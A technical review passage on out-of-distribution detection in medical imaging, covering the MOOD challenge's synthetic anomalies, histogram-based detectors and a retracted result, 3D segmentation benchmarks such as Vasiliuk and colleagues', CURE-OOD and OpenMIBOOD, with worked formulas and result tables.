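If mᵢ is 1 inside the shape and 0 outside, and G is a Gaussian blur, the mixing factor at voxel i is

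aᵢ = α · (G ∗ m)ᵢ

and the new brightness is

x′ᵢ = (1 − aᵢ)xᵢ + aᵢyᵢ

where x is the original scan and y is the foreign patch. Suppose the original brightness is 0.3, the foreign brightness is 0.7 and α is 0.8. Without the blur, the brightness jumps from 0.30 to 0.62 at the edge of the shape. With it, a voxel where the mixing factor has fallen to 0.4 has a brightness of 0.46, which softens the jump. The blur is only three, five or seven voxels wide, so it changes the border and leaves the middle of a large anomaly untouched.

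As in FPI, the network learns to predict the mixing factor at each voxel. It trains on blocks of 160 × 160 × 160 voxels because a whole scan would require too much memory. At test time, it processes overlapping blocks and combines their predictions, giving more weight to the centre of each block. The final entry used ten networks for each body part, two for each of five divisions of the training data. One network in each pair trained only on anomalies with sharp edges, and the other also trained on ones with smoothed edges.

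The sample-level score is the average of the 100 highest voxel scores:

s(x) = (1/100) Σ f(x)ᵢ, summed over the 100 highest-scoring voxels

This avoids the dilution caused by averaging over a whole scan. If a small lesion contains 500 voxels with scores of 0.9, the scan scores at least 0.9, however much healthy tissue surrounds the lesion. But a small false alarm can raise the scan's score just as much. Naval Marimont and Tarroni resampled the abdominal scans to a resolution of 1 mm, at which 100 voxels have the volume of a cube less than 5 mm wide.

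Naval Marimont and Tarroni's entry came first at sample level on both the brain and the abdomen. At pixel level, it came first on the abdomen and fourth on the brain, which was enough for first place overall. The paper gives these ranks but not the scores, so the size of the lead is unknown. They suggest that the brain result was weaker because they had tuned their settings only on abdominal scans.

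### Which changes improved detection

The organisers gave teams no detailed feedback, so Naval Marimont and Tarroni reserved a fifth of the training scans for their own tests. The abdominal test set had 50 normal scans and 210 with artificial anomalies. The anomalies included added noise, deformations, reflections and shifted tissue, all of which Tan and colleagues had used to test FPI. Naval Marimont and Tarroni added 60 scans in which patches of noise had smoothed edges.

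The first network, trained on sharp-edged cuboids, had a pixel-level AP of 0.845 without the 60 smooth-edged scans and 0.740 with them. It had apparently learned to respond to the sharp border as well as the foreign tissue. Prevalence is unlikely to explain the drop, because adding abnormal scans normally raises the AP expected by chance.

The next table gives the pixel-level AP on all 260 scans:

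| Training anomalies | Network trained on sharp edges | Network trained on sharp and smooth edges | Both networks combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cuboids, up to 64 voxels wide | 0.740 | 0.681 | Not tested |
| Mixed shapes, up to 64 voxels wide | 0.817 | 0.721 | 0.881 |
| Mixed shapes, up to 128 voxels wide | 0.874 | 0.894 | 0.940 |

Varying the shapes raised the AP of both kinds of network. The mixture contained cuboids, spheres and irregular shapes, so it is unclear how much the random brush contributed. Spheres alone might have provided much of the benefit.

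Smoothing the edges had a less consistent effect. With anomalies up to 64 voxels wide, it lowered the AP, even though the test included smooth edges. Naval Marimont and Tarroni found in individual scans that the network had improved on the harder anomalies but become worse on those with sharp edges. Smoothing helped a single network only after they had doubled the maximum size and increased the overlap between blocks from a quarter to a half. Combining the two networks worked better than either alone, probably because they made different mistakes.

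The differences within the table are useful for designing a synthetic-anomaly detector, although the paper reports no repeated runs to show how much they vary by chance. The AP of 0.940 can't be compared with scores from the challenge, which had different anomalies and probably a different chance level. None of the 260 scans was included for a real disease, so the experiment can't show whether irregular shapes or soft edges make a network better at finding real disease.

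### Poisson blending

The team behind FPI had already proposed another solution to the problem of sharp edges. Their Poisson image interpolation (PII), published in 2021, uses a photo-editing technique that preserves the changes in brightness within a patch but adjusts its overall brightness to match the surroundings. In its basic form, the technique finds the new values f inside a region by minimising

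Σ ‖∇f − ∇y‖²

while keeping f equal to the original scan x on the boundary. The gradient ∇ is the change in brightness from one pixel to the next, and y is again the foreign patch.

For example, suppose the original scan has a brightness of 0.2 everywhere and a foreign strip has the values 0.6, 0.7, 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6. Copying the strip into the scan creates a jump from 0.2 to 0.6 at each end. Poisson blending removes these jumps but keeps the bump, because it fixes the ends at 0.2 and preserves the steps between pixels, which gives 0.2, 0.3, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

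If the foreign strip had been 0.6 throughout, it would have contained no steps to preserve, and the result would have been 0.2 everywhere. Basic Poisson blending therefore removes a uniformly bright patch. The smoothing used by the 2022 winner would change only the patch's border and keep the middle bright. Poisson blending looks more suitable for training a network to detect unusual texture, and edge smoothing for unusual brightness, but a direct comparison would be needed to confirm this.

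Naval Marimont and Tarroni preferred smoothing because it is simpler and faster to compute. They did not test it against PII or against Natural Synthetic Anomalies, a later method that adds further alterations to the patches and restricts where they can go. Their success in the challenge is therefore not evidence that smoothing is more accurate than Poisson blending.

### Does the challenge reward resemblance?

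The main objection to the challenge is that a network trained on pasted defects has an advantage when the test consists largely of pasted defects. Suppose 90% of the anomalies in a test are synthetic and 10% are real lesions. At the same false-alarm rate, detector A finds 95% of the synthetic anomalies and 40% of the lesions, while detector B finds 80% and 60%. A scores higher because it finds 89.5% of all anomalies and B finds 78%, but a hospital would probably prefer B because it finds more of the real lesions.

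*Solving Sample-Level Out-of-Distribution Detection on 3D Medical Images* (2022) objects that published knowledge of MOOD's artificial changes encourages teams to design methods for those changes instead of a general detector. The researchers behind it had an interest in the matter, since their detector, based on brightness histograms, lost to only one entry at sample level in 2022. But the organisers' secrecy only partly protects against this problem. Teams couldn't see the test scans, but the 2020 paper had described the categories of anomaly, and the organisers kept them in 2022.

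Naval Marimont and Tarroni's experiment with smooth edges shows that resemblance between training and test anomalies can affect a detector's score. The network trained on sharp-edged cuboids did worse when the test included anomalies without the sharp borders it had learned to use. Real tumours often have blurred borders too. The experiment doesn't show how much such resemblance affected scores in the challenge, because the edges of the hidden anomalies are unknown.

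In their paper on the 2020 edition, Zimmerer and colleagues accepted that some of the gains might come from a similarity, which they called coincidental, between the training tasks and their synthetic anomalies. Teams could also have benefited from tuning their programs on synthetic scans. But they pointed out that the same methods were among the best on natural anomalies, and that follow-up papers had reported good results on other medical data.

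The organisers preferred synthetic anomalies because a test built from one or two common diseases favours programs that are good at finding those diseases, whereas a detector of unexpected findings should work on conditions nobody has specified. By controlling the size, contrast and texture of an anomaly, they could also find out when a detector begins to fail.

Their reply is reasonable at sample level, where the test included some natural conditions. But ranking among the best of eight entries does not make a detector good, since even the leading entry had trouble with most medical anomalies. Zimmerer and colleagues also did not publish a table of each team's scores on natural anomalies alone, so readers cannot check how the ranking would change without the synthetic ones. The reply does not apply at pixel level, where every anomaly in the 2020 and 2022 tests was artificial.

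Not all of the follow-up papers are relevant to the dispute either. One of the three that Zimmerer and colleagues cite at this point is about an autoencoder that compares images by their features, so its success on other data does not show that training on pasted defects helps a network find disease.

### Evidence from real scans

The most direct evidence is Tan and colleagues' test on CT slices with real lesions, where FPI beat the other detectors trained without lesion labels, as one would expect from the organisers' reply. However, FPI was much less accurate there than on the team's artificial brain anomalies. Training on synthetic defects seems to help a network detect real lesions, but scores on synthetic tests greatly overstate the benefit.

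This result applies only to FPI. Naval Marimont and Tarroni left a comparison in clinically relevant settings to future work, so their paper doesn't show whether the improvements that won in 2022 also helped with lesions.

*Solving Sample-Level Out-of-Distribution Detection on 3D Medical Images* provides less direct evidence. The researchers built their own version of a winning MOOD method, combining pasted patches, irregular masks and the average of the 100 highest voxel scores. They trained it on one dataset and measured how well it distinguished new scans in that dataset from scans in other datasets. They also tested it on artificial corruptions such as blurring, shuffled voxels and missing slices.

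| Type of scan | AUROC on artificial corruptions | Average AUROC on other datasets |
|---|---|---|
| CT | 0.794 | 0.517 |
| MRI | 0.909 | 0.981 |

The CT results fit the objection, since the detector recognised many of the artificial corruptions but did little better than chance on real scans from elsewhere. On MRI, however, artificial corruptions were harder to detect than scans from other datasets. If success depended only on resemblance to pasted defects, the detector should have failed on those scans too.

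A detector that fails on another CT dataset could still find a tumour, because it was trained to find a foreign region inside an otherwise normal scan. A different scanner can change the whole image at once, leaving no such region to find. One CT dataset contained a disease absent from the training scans, COVID-19, and the AUROC on it was only 0.372, worse than chance. The researchers warn that these datasets may also differ in equipment and scanning protocol, so the score doesn't isolate the effect of the disease.

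Testing these detectors on many rare diseases would address the objection more directly. *NOVA* (2025) argues that synthetic anomalies are no substitute for real ones from rare or previously unseen diseases. It also criticises the usual tumour and stroke datasets, because researchers who repeatedly test on the same few diseases can end up tailoring their methods to them. *NOVA* provides about 900 brain MRI scans for testing only, covering 281 rare conditions, with boxes drawn by experts around the abnormalities.

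NOVA has about three scans per condition, so it is better suited to measuring general performance than to finding which diseases a detector misses. Its scans come from varied imaging protocols, and the MOOD organisers warned in 2022 that combining sources introduces a shift unrelated to disease. A detector trained on MOOD's brain scans, which come from a single scanner, might flag every NOVA scan because the equipment differs. The experts' boxes reduce this problem because researchers can use them to check whether the detector marked the abnormal area.

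## 3D scans: simple intensity statistics against deep detectors

One detector, from the researchers who criticised the MOOD challenge for its artificial anomalies, uses no neural network and only counts how many voxels of each brightness a scan contains. It looked almost perfect in the first results, but the researchers withdrew those after finding an error, and the corrected results are more mixed. The method is still a useful check on other benchmarks. If these counts can separate ID from OOD scans, a deep detector's high score on the same test does not show that it recognised anything more complicated.

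### How intensity histogram features work

The method, intensity histogram features (IHF), has four steps:

1. *Standardise the scan.* Resample it to voxels of 1 × 1 × 1.5 mm. On CT, cut off values outside −1350 to 300 Hounsfield units, a scale on which air is about −1000 and water is 0. MRI has no such scale, so cut off the darkest and brightest 1% of each scan. Then rescale all values to run from 0 to 1.
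2. *Make the histogram.* Divide this range into m equal bins and record the share of voxels in each.
3. *Reduce it.* Use principal component analysis (PCA) to find the directions in which the training histograms vary most, and keep enough of them to account for 99.99% of the variance. This step is optional.
4. *Measure a distance.* Compare the reduced histogram with those of the training scans, using either the Mahalanobis distance from their overall mean (IHF-Mah) or the distance to the nearest training scan (IHF-NN).

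Here is a made-up example with four bins and three training scans of the chest:

| Scan | Darkest | Dark | Bright | Brightest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training A | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Training B | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| Training C | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| New chest scan | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Abdominal scan | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.05 |

The training scans differ only in how they divide voxels between the first and third bins, as they might if some patients had larger lungs. PCA can therefore replace the four numbers with one:

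t = ((e₁ − 0.50) − (e₃ − 0.25)) / √2

The training scans have t values of 0, −0.14 and 0.14. The new chest scan has −0.07 and the abdominal scan −0.46, so their distances to the nearest training scan are 0.07 and 0.32. Their Mahalanobis scores are 0.4 and 15.8. The abdominal scan is much more suspicious under both versions. PCA discarded the rise in the second bin because the training scans did not vary there, but keeping 99.99% of the variance should make such losses small in practice.

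A histogram contains no information about position, so shuffling all the voxels of a scan would leave its score unchanged. A lesion of 500 voxels in a scan of 10 million moves only 0.005% of the voxels to another bin. IHF is therefore suited to detecting changes that affect much of the scan, such as a different body part or scanner setting, and will usually miss a small tumour.

### The withdrawn results

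In *Solving Sample-Level Out-of-Distribution Detection on 3D Medical Images*, IHF had an AUROC of at least 0.99 on all 11 OOD datasets. The averages were:

| Detector | CT | MRI |
|---|---|---|
| IHF | 0.996 | 0.999 |
| SVD (nearest neighbour on compressed network features) | 0.801 | 0.928 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.755 | 0.611 |
| MSP | 0.624 | 0.490 |
| Rebuilt MOOD 2022 winner | 0.557 | 0.963 |

The researchers concluded that their method had solved the problem in its current form. They withdrew the paper on 23 June 2023, saying that an error in the IHF code had inflated the AUROCs and that this conclusion was false.

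Later that year, the same four researchers published new figures in a journal article, *Limitations of Out-of-Distribution Detection in 3D Medical Image Segmentation* (Vasiliuk, Frolova and colleagues, 2023). The AUROC for chest CT from other scanners was 0.73, compared with the withdrawn figure of 0.994. For abdominal CT, IHF-Mah fell from 0.994 to 0.85. On real MRI datasets, IHF still scored 1.00. The two studies also differ in other ways, so the coding error may not explain the whole change.

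The previous section's AUROCs for a rebuilt MOOD winner also come from the withdrawn paper. In the later article, that detector's AUROC on COVID-19 scans is 0.66 instead of 0.372, so it is no longer worse than chance. The broader pattern remains. On CT, the detector averages 0.79 on artificial changes and 0.65 on real ones, while on MRI it does better on real changes (0.85 against 0.52).

### Thirteen kinds of shift

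Vasiliuk and colleagues built their benchmark around segmentation, in which a network outlines a structure voxel by voxel. They trained one network to outline lung nodules on chest CT, using 883 scans from the LIDC-IDRI collection. They trained another to outline vestibular schwannomas, benign tumours on the nerve for hearing and balance, using 239 MRI scans. They held back a fifth of the CT scans and a third of the MRI scans for testing.

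They measured segmentation quality with the Dice score. If A is the set of voxels that the network marks and B is the correct set, then

Dice = 2|A ∩ B| / (|A| + |B|)

A perfect outline scores 1. On ID test scans, the average was 0.50 for nodules and 0.92 for schwannomas.

| Setup | OOD scans | Dice |
|---|---|---|
| CT: head | 75 head scans | 0.21 |
| CT: liver | 201 abdominal scans | 0.03 |
| CT: COVID-19 | 120 chest scans | 0.00 |
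| CT: scanner | 841 scans with nodules, from other scanners | 0.18 |
| CT: elastic | ID scans with artificially warped tissue | 0.13 |
| CT: image noise | ID scans with one block blurred, made noisy or changed in contrast | 0.32 |
| MRI: glioblastoma | 262 scans of another brain tumour, same scanner model | 0.86 |
| MRI: healthy | 359 healthy brains | 0.85 |
| MRI: scanner | 105 scans with schwannomas, from other scanners | 0.89 |
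| MRI: K-space noise | ID scans with an imitated stripe artefact | 0.83 |
| MRI: anisotropy | ID scans with reduced resolution in one direction | 0.87 |
| MRI: motion | ID scans with imitated patient movement | 0.91 |
| MRI: image noise | As for CT | 0.57 |

Every shift badly damaged nodule segmentation. On MRI, only image noise did much harm.

Four of the detectors came from work on classification. Entropy averages the uncertainty of the softmax output over the voxels marked as nodule or tumour. A deep ensemble and Monte Carlo dropout each make five predictions and measure how much the predictions vary. Generalised ODIN (G-ODIN) changes the network's output layer. The two detectors designed for 3D scans were SVD and MOOD-1, a new version of the rebuilt MOOD winner. SVD uses singular value decomposition to summarise the network's features in a short list of numbers, then measures the distance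 to the nearest training scan.

The benchmark includes a deliberately crude rule called "Volume", which flags a scan if the marked nodule or tumour is unusually small or large compared with those on ID scans. The benchmark leaves out reconstruction-based detectors because they performed poorly in earlier work, so it offers no new evidence about them.

### Results by setup

The main measure is the FPR at 95% TPR, which is the share of OOD scans that a detector accepts when it accepts 95% of ID scans. Lower is better, and random guessing scores 0.95. The table omits Monte Carlo dropout, whose averages were almost the same as the ensemble's.

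| Setup | IHF-NN | IHF-Mah | SVD | MOOD-1 | G-ODIN | Volume | Ensemble | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CT: head | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.12 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| CT: liver | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.13 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.78 |
| CT: COVID-19 | 0.54 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.82 | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| CT: scanner | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.73 | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.83 |
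| CT: elastic | 0.15 | 0.67 | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.59 | 0.81 | 0.37 | 0.84 |
| CT: image noise | 0.49 | 0.62 | 0.37 | 0.11 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| MRI: glioblastoma | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| MRI: healthy | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| MRI: scanner | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.15 | 0.00 | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.89 |
| MRI: K-space noise | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.36 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.73 |
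| MRI: anisotropy | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.57 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| MRI: motion | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.58 | 0.73 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| MRI: image noise | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

Vasiliuk and colleagues averaged each detector's mean FPRs on CT and MRI. G-ODIN, the best detector not designed for segmentation, had an overall FPR of 0.59, compared with 0.38 for MOOD-1, 0.31 for SVD and 0.25 for IHF-NN. None of these is good enough for a hospital that needs protection from unknown kinds of scan, since even IHF-NN would accept a quarter of such scans.

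The best detector depends on the shift. SVD is far ahead on abdominal CT, but it accepts 75% of COVID-19 scans and does worse there than the ensemble. G-ODIN is perfect on healthy brains and on MRI from other scanners, but close to chance on motion. IHF-NN accepts none of the OOD scans in six setups, but 88% of the CT scans from other scanners. No detector handles this last shift well, although it is the most ordinary of them.

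IHF-NN leads SVD overall only because of the artificial corruptions, although IHF's inventors are among the strongest critics of synthetic tests. On the seven setups with real scans, SVD ranks first, with an average of the CT and MRI means of 0.22, followed by IHF-NN at 0.24 and MOOD-1 at 0.30.

The ranking also depends on the metric. By AUROC, MOOD-1 falls behind G-ODIN and even slightly behind the Volume rule. On healthy brains it catches 89% of OOD scans but has an AUROC of only 0.86, which is possible only if the missed scans scored lower than nearly all the ID scans. AUROC drops further the lower the missed scans rank, whereas the FPR only counts them as missed.

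Entropy does poorly on MRI partly because of how it scores scans in which the network finds no tumour. The detector has no voxels to average over in these scans, and the researchers gave them a score of 0, the lowest possible. Healthy brains therefore tend to score lower than ID scans, which all contain a tumour, and Entropy's AUROC on them is 0.15. Giving empty predictions the highest score instead might have turned one of Entropy's worst results into one of its best.

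### The case against synthetic corruptions

Vasiliuk and colleagues modelled their image-noise setup on earlier work, including the MOOD challenge, but objected that no medical imaging process produces a scan with a random block of noise, blur or altered contrast. MOOD-1 ranked first in this setup on both CT and MRI. They attributed this to the similarity between the corrupted blocks and the foreign patches that MOOD-1 is trained to find. In their view, success on such a test has no clinical value and biases the comparison.

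MOOD-1 has the lowest mean FPR over all six CT setups, at 0.36, compared with 0.43 for IHF-NN. Without image noise, the two detectors are tied at 0.42.

The objection is weaker for some synthetic corruptions than for others. K-space noise imitates a real fault in the data from which a scanner computes an MRI image, and simulated motion imitates the real movement of patients during scans. MOOD-1 accepted 88% of the OOD scans with k-space noise and 73% of those with motion, so a synthetic test does not necessarily favour a detector trained on synthetic anomalies.

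Artificial corruptions also let researchers control the strength of a change, which real datasets don't allow because their differences aren't graded by severity. Vasiliuk and colleagues used five levels, from barely noticeable to severe. IHF detected changes at the lowest level, whereas Entropy began to work only at the third. MOOD-1's results depended more on the type of corruption than on its strength.

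Their second criticism is that if a simple cue solves a test, researchers can design a detector around that cue and mistake its success for a general ability to recognise unfamiliar scans. IHF's perfect results show that several of the shifts amount to a change in brightness. The healthy brains, for instance, came from different scanners and from people who had received no contrast agent, the injected substance that makes tumours appear brighter.

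This problem affects real scans as well as synthetic ones. The Volume rule accepted none of the healthy brains and only 1% of those with glioblastoma. Vasiliuk and colleagues note that the segmentation network often correctly marks nothing on a healthy brain. Since every ID scan contains a schwannoma, a rule that flags empty predictions will catch most healthy scans without detecting anything unusual in the image.

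*MedIAnomaly* (2024), a comparison of anomaly detectors, reports a similar shortcut for finding tumours. It used brain tumour scans from the BraTS2021 collection, taken with a type of MRI called FLAIR, in which most of the tumour region looks brighter than healthy tissue. Marking every voxel above a brightness threshold gave the second-best Dice score, ahead of advanced detectors based on diffusion models. A high score on these scans is therefore weak evidence that a detector can find a tumour as dark as the tissue around it.

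### Checking whether detectors rely on simple cues

To see whether the other detectors were using the same cues, Vasiliuk and colleagues compared them with IHF-NN and Volume by means of the Fechner correlation. For each setup, this measure asks whether a detector's FPR is above or below that detector's own average. If two detectors fall on the same side in C setups and on opposite sides in D, then

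r = (C − D) / (C + D)

For example, SVD and Volume are on the same side in ten of the 13 setups, so r = (10 − 3)/13 = 0.54.

| Detector | Correlation with IHF-NN | Correlation with Volume |
|---|---|---|
| IHF-Mah | 0.85 | 0.38 |
| SVD | 0.38 | 0.54 |
| MOOD-1 | 0.23 | 0.38 |
| G-ODIN | −0.08 | 0.38 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.08 | 0.23 |
| Ensemble | −0.08 | 0.08 |
| Entropy | −0.23 | 0.23 |

Vasiliuk and colleagues concluded that most of the deep detectors do not rely on brightness or predicted volume. The exception was SVD, which they warned might fail on new kinds of scan where the predicted volume changes little.

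The evidence for this warning is weak. Volume has a below-average FPR in only three setups (head CT, glioblastoma and healthy brains). SVD also has a below-average FPR in those three, but it does in six setups overall, and six setups chosen at random would include all three of Volume's about 7% of the time. SVD must also be using some other information on abdominal CT scans, where it accepts only 13% and Volume accepts 84%, and on MRI scans from other scanners, where it accepts none and Volume accepts 74%.

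Low correlations are not very reassuring either, because a detector that does badly almost everywhere, as Entropy does, will correlate weakly with a good one whatever information it uses. The measure compares patterns of success and failure, so it shows only indirectly which cue a detector depends on. A more direct test would be to match ID and OOD scans on brightness and predicted volume, then measure how much each detector's performance drops.

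### When flagging a scan is a mistake

IHF flags every glioblastoma scan, but the segmentation network handles most of them well. In a companion paper, Vasiliuk, Frolova and colleagues (2023), in *Redesigning Out-of-Distribution Detection on 3D Medical Images*, argued that a detector should be judged by the errors it prevents. They proposed the expected performance drop (EPD):

EPD = mean over OOD scans of (S₀ − S(x)) · a(x)

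S₀ is the average Dice score on ID scans, S(x) is the score on an OOD scan, and a(x) is 1 if the detector accepts the scan and 0 if it rejects it. The threshold must accept 95% of ID scans. Suppose S₀ is 0.90 and there are four OOD scans. If the detector rejects two and accepts two with Dice scores of 0.90 and 0.50, the EPD is (0 + 0.40 + 0 + 0)/4 = 0.10. A lower EPD is better, and accepting a badly segmented scan raises it more than accepting a mediocre one.

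| Detector | EPD, CT | EPD, MRI |
|---|---|---|
| MOOD-1 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| SVD | 0.16 | 0.00 |
| IHF | 0.16 | 0.00 |
| G-ODIN | 0.23 | 0.06 |
| Entropy | 0.29 | −0.01 |
| No detector | 0.38 | 0.05 |

These averages cover 11 of the 13 setups, without image noise. On CT, every detector reduced the damage. On MRI, there was little damage to prevent. Entropy had the best EPD there, even though it was the worst detector by AUROC, and it accepted many scans from healthy people and glioblastoma patients, on which the network did better than on the average ID scan. G-ODIN had a high AUROC on MRI but did slightly worse than using no detector, probably because it changes the segmentation network.

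EPD is also flawed, because a rejected scan always adds zero to the score and the radiologist's time isn't counted. IHF therefore scores about zero on MRI by sending nearly all the OOD scans to a radiologist, including those the network could have handled.

### Simple features trained on OOD examples

IHF learns only from ID scans. *A Comparative Study of Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, VUNO's May 2026 study of retinal photographs, tested decision trees that used simple measurements. The trees had an easier task than IHF because they also trained on labelled OOD images. They matched a deep network's perfect AUROC by relying mainly on the photographs' round outline, dark corners and smooth texture. CT scans of the same organ from two scanners do not differ so obviously in outline, so the result does not apply to them.

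Since accuracy was no longer a reason to prefer either method, the VUNO researchers compared speed and reported that the trees were about six times faster at the lowest resolution. The next table gives the time per image on an ordinary processor, with and without loading the image and model.

| Resolution (trees / network) | Trees: total | Trees: without loading | Network: total | Network: without loading |
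|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full / 512 × 512 | 396 ms | 381 ms | 229 ms | 52 ms |
| Half / 256 × 256 | 119 ms | 104 ms | 197 ms | 22 ms |
| Quarter / 128 × 128 | 50 ms | 35 ms | 188 ms | 15 ms |
| Eighth / 64 × 64 | 31 ms | 16 ms | 183 ms | 10 ms |

The network is slower almost entirely because of loading time. A hospital server that keeps the model in memory would load it once instead of for every image, and the network might then be faster than the trees. The trees would still suit a device that has little memory or restarts the program for each photograph.

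Labelled examples can also help on harder 3D tasks. Rangnekar and Veeraraghavan (2025), in *Tumor-anchored deep feature random forests for out-of-distribution detection in lung cancer segmentation*, combined decision trees with deep features. Their detector, RF-Deep, works as follows:

1. A segmentation network marks possible lung tumours on a CT scan. On OOD scans it usually marks something too, wrongly.
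2. The program cuts out four blocks, each 128 mm wide, around the marked areas.
3. It averages the network's features over each block, at five depths of the network.
4. A random forest, trained on as few as 20 ID and 20 OOD scans, gives each block a probability of being OOD. The scan's score is the average.

If the network marks nothing, RF-Deep can assign the maximum score, the opposite of the rule that worsened Entropy's results. RF-Deep's AUROC was above 0.93 on chest scans of patients with pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lung) or with negative COVID-19 tests, four to seven percentage points higher than the next method. On kidney cancer scans and healthy abdominal scans, it was above 0.99.

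Rangnekar and Veeraraghavan argue that distances between simple image statistics can distinguish whole datasets but struggle with individual scans. Their approach focuses on the suspicious region, which a histogram of the whole scan would dilute. However, it also learns from OOD examples, so its high AUROCs cannot be compared directly with IHF's. A combined version still had AUROCs above 0.94 on two OOD sets that were not used in training, COVID-19 and breast cancer.

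### Shifts from recorded scanner settings

A benchmark can avoid unrealistic corruptions by sorting real scans according to how the hospital made them. *CURE-OOD*, also from May 2026, does this with planning scans of 2,366 patients who had radiotherapy for head and neck cancer between 2005 and 2017. The scan files record the CT settings, and the researchers put the more common range of each setting in the ID group:

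| Setting | ID | OOD |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel spacing | 0.976–1.172 mm | 0.805–0.969 mm |
| Exposure time | 1,000 ms | 1,831–2,289 ms |
| Slice thickness | 2 mm | 2.5 mm |
| X-ray tube current | 300 | 305–490 |

Each test set contains 100 ID and 100 OOD scans. All the patients come from one collection, so this avoids the usual comparison between unrelated datasets. But some OOD scans, such as those with a tube current of 305, hardly differ from the ID ones. The researchers also resampled every scan to a common resolution, which must remove part of the difference in pixel spacing and slice thickness. Because hospitals change their equipment over the years, patients scanned with different settings may also differ in disease or treatment.

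The models predict survival and local, regional and distant relapse. The C-index, the share of comparable pairs of patients that a model ranks correctly by risk, fell in all 16 combinations of outcome and setting. It fell by between 0.001 and 0.061 for overall survival, and by 0.299, from 0.891 to 0.593, for distant relapse under a change of exposure time. The larger drops are uncertain because only about 12% of the patients had a distant relapse and 6% a regional one, so a test set of 100 has few events.

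The detectors did very poorly. These are AUROCs averaged over the four settings:

| Detector | Survival | Local relapse | Regional relapse | Distant relapse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 0.414 | 0.418 | 0.453 | 0.445 |
| ODIN | 0.473 | 0.497 | 0.507 | 0.527 |
| MSP | 0.497 | 0.506 | 0.524 | 0.548 |
| HazardDev | 0.587 | 0.585 | 0.569 | 0.560 |

With 100 scans in each group, a detector that guesses at random would often have an AUROC between 0.42 and 0.58 on a single setting, so many of the individual results are indistinguishable from chance. However, the energy score averages below 0.5 for all four outcomes.

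The researchers attribute this reversal to the meaning of logits in a survival model, where a larger logit does not indicate greater confidence. ID scans tended to get strongly negative logits, while those of OOD scans were closer to zero. Suppose a model has eight logits, all −2 for an ID scan and all −1 for an OOD scan. With T = 1, the ID scan's energy is −0.08 and the OOD scan's is −1.08. The detector treats high energy as a sign of OOD, so it flags the ID scan. MSP depends only on the differences between logits and gives both scans 1/8, which may be why its results are closer to chance than reversed.

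HazardDev is the researchers' own baseline. The hazard h(tᵢ) is the predicted probability that the event occurs in period i, given that it has not occurred earlier. HazardDev adds up the differences from the average training patient, h̄(tᵢ):

s(x) = Σᵢ (h(tᵢ) − h̄(tᵢ))

Because h̄ is the same for everyone, subtracting it does not affect the ranking, so HazardDev ranks patients by their total predicted risk. It will flag a very ill patient scanned with the usual settings and accept a low-risk patient scanned with unusual ones. Its modest lead shows that predicted risk was higher in the OOD groups, whether because of the scanner settings or because those patients were sicker.

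All ten detectors in the main comparison compute their scores from the model's output. Including IHF would have been informative, because exposure time and tube current change the amount of noise in a scan and therefore probably its histogram.

Even a detector that recognised the settings perfectly might not give the most useful warnings. Across the 16 combinations, the drop in C-index had a rank correlation of only 0.05 with HazardDev's detection performance. Some changes of setting that were relatively easy to detect did little harm to the predictions, while others that were harder to detect did much more.

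## OpenMIBOOD: 24 detectors on histology, endoscopy and brain MRI

OpenMIBOOD, which Gutbrod and colleagues presented in June 2025 at CVPR, a computer vision conference, tests 24 post-hoc detectors on tissue slides, surgical videos and brain scans. Unlike the main comparison in *CURE-OOD*, it includes detectors that use the model's internal features as well as ones that use its output. Feature-based detectors did best on average, and several confidence-based ones did worse than chance. But the top detector's score is hard to interpret, because much of it seems to come from recognising scanners and stains.

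### Three tasks and 14 datasets

Each of the three benchmarks takes its name from its ID dataset and has its own classifier.

| Benchmark | Classifier's task | Network | ID test images | F1-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIDOG | Breast cancer slides: dividing cell, look-alike or other tissue | ResNet-50 | 251 | 81.88 |
| PhaKIR | Video of gallbladder removal: one of six instruments, or none | ResNet-18 | 427 | 80.08 |
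| OASIS-3 | Brain MRI: Alzheimer's disease or normal cognition | R(2+1)D, a video network | 181 | 73.65 |

A perfect classifier has an F1-score of 100. The ID test sets are small and not very varied. The 251 histology images are 50 × 50 pixel squares from only five slides, and all 427 endoscopy images come from a single operation.

Gutbrod and colleagues sorted the other images into three groups:

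| Benchmark | Covariate shift | Near-OOD | Far-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIDOG | Breast cancer slides from other scanners | Six other tumour types, from people and dogs | Cervical cells in another stain (CCAgT); breast cells drawn out with a needle (FNAC 2019) |
| PhaKIR | Frames with medium or heavy smoke | Gallbladder removal with other instruments (Cholec80); bowel surgery (EndoSeg15); robotic kidney surgery on pigs (EndoSeg18) | Bowel polyps (Kvasir-SEG); cataract surgery (CATARACTS) |
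| OASIS-3 | T2-weighted MRI; T1-weighted MRI from a withheld scanner | Strokes (ATLAS); brain tumours (BraTS); CT scans from OASIS-3 | Heart MRI (MSD-H); abdominal MRI (CHAOS) |

T1-weighted and T2-weighted MRI scans show the same tissue at different brightness levels. The classifier was trained only on T1-weighted scans.

Under OpenOOD, a detector should accept covariate-shifted images. Gutbrod and colleagues instead measure how well each detector separates them from ID images. They argue that medical training data is often too scarce to make a model robust to a new scanner, and that detecting the scanner change is more useful in those cases.

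### Four detectors that use features

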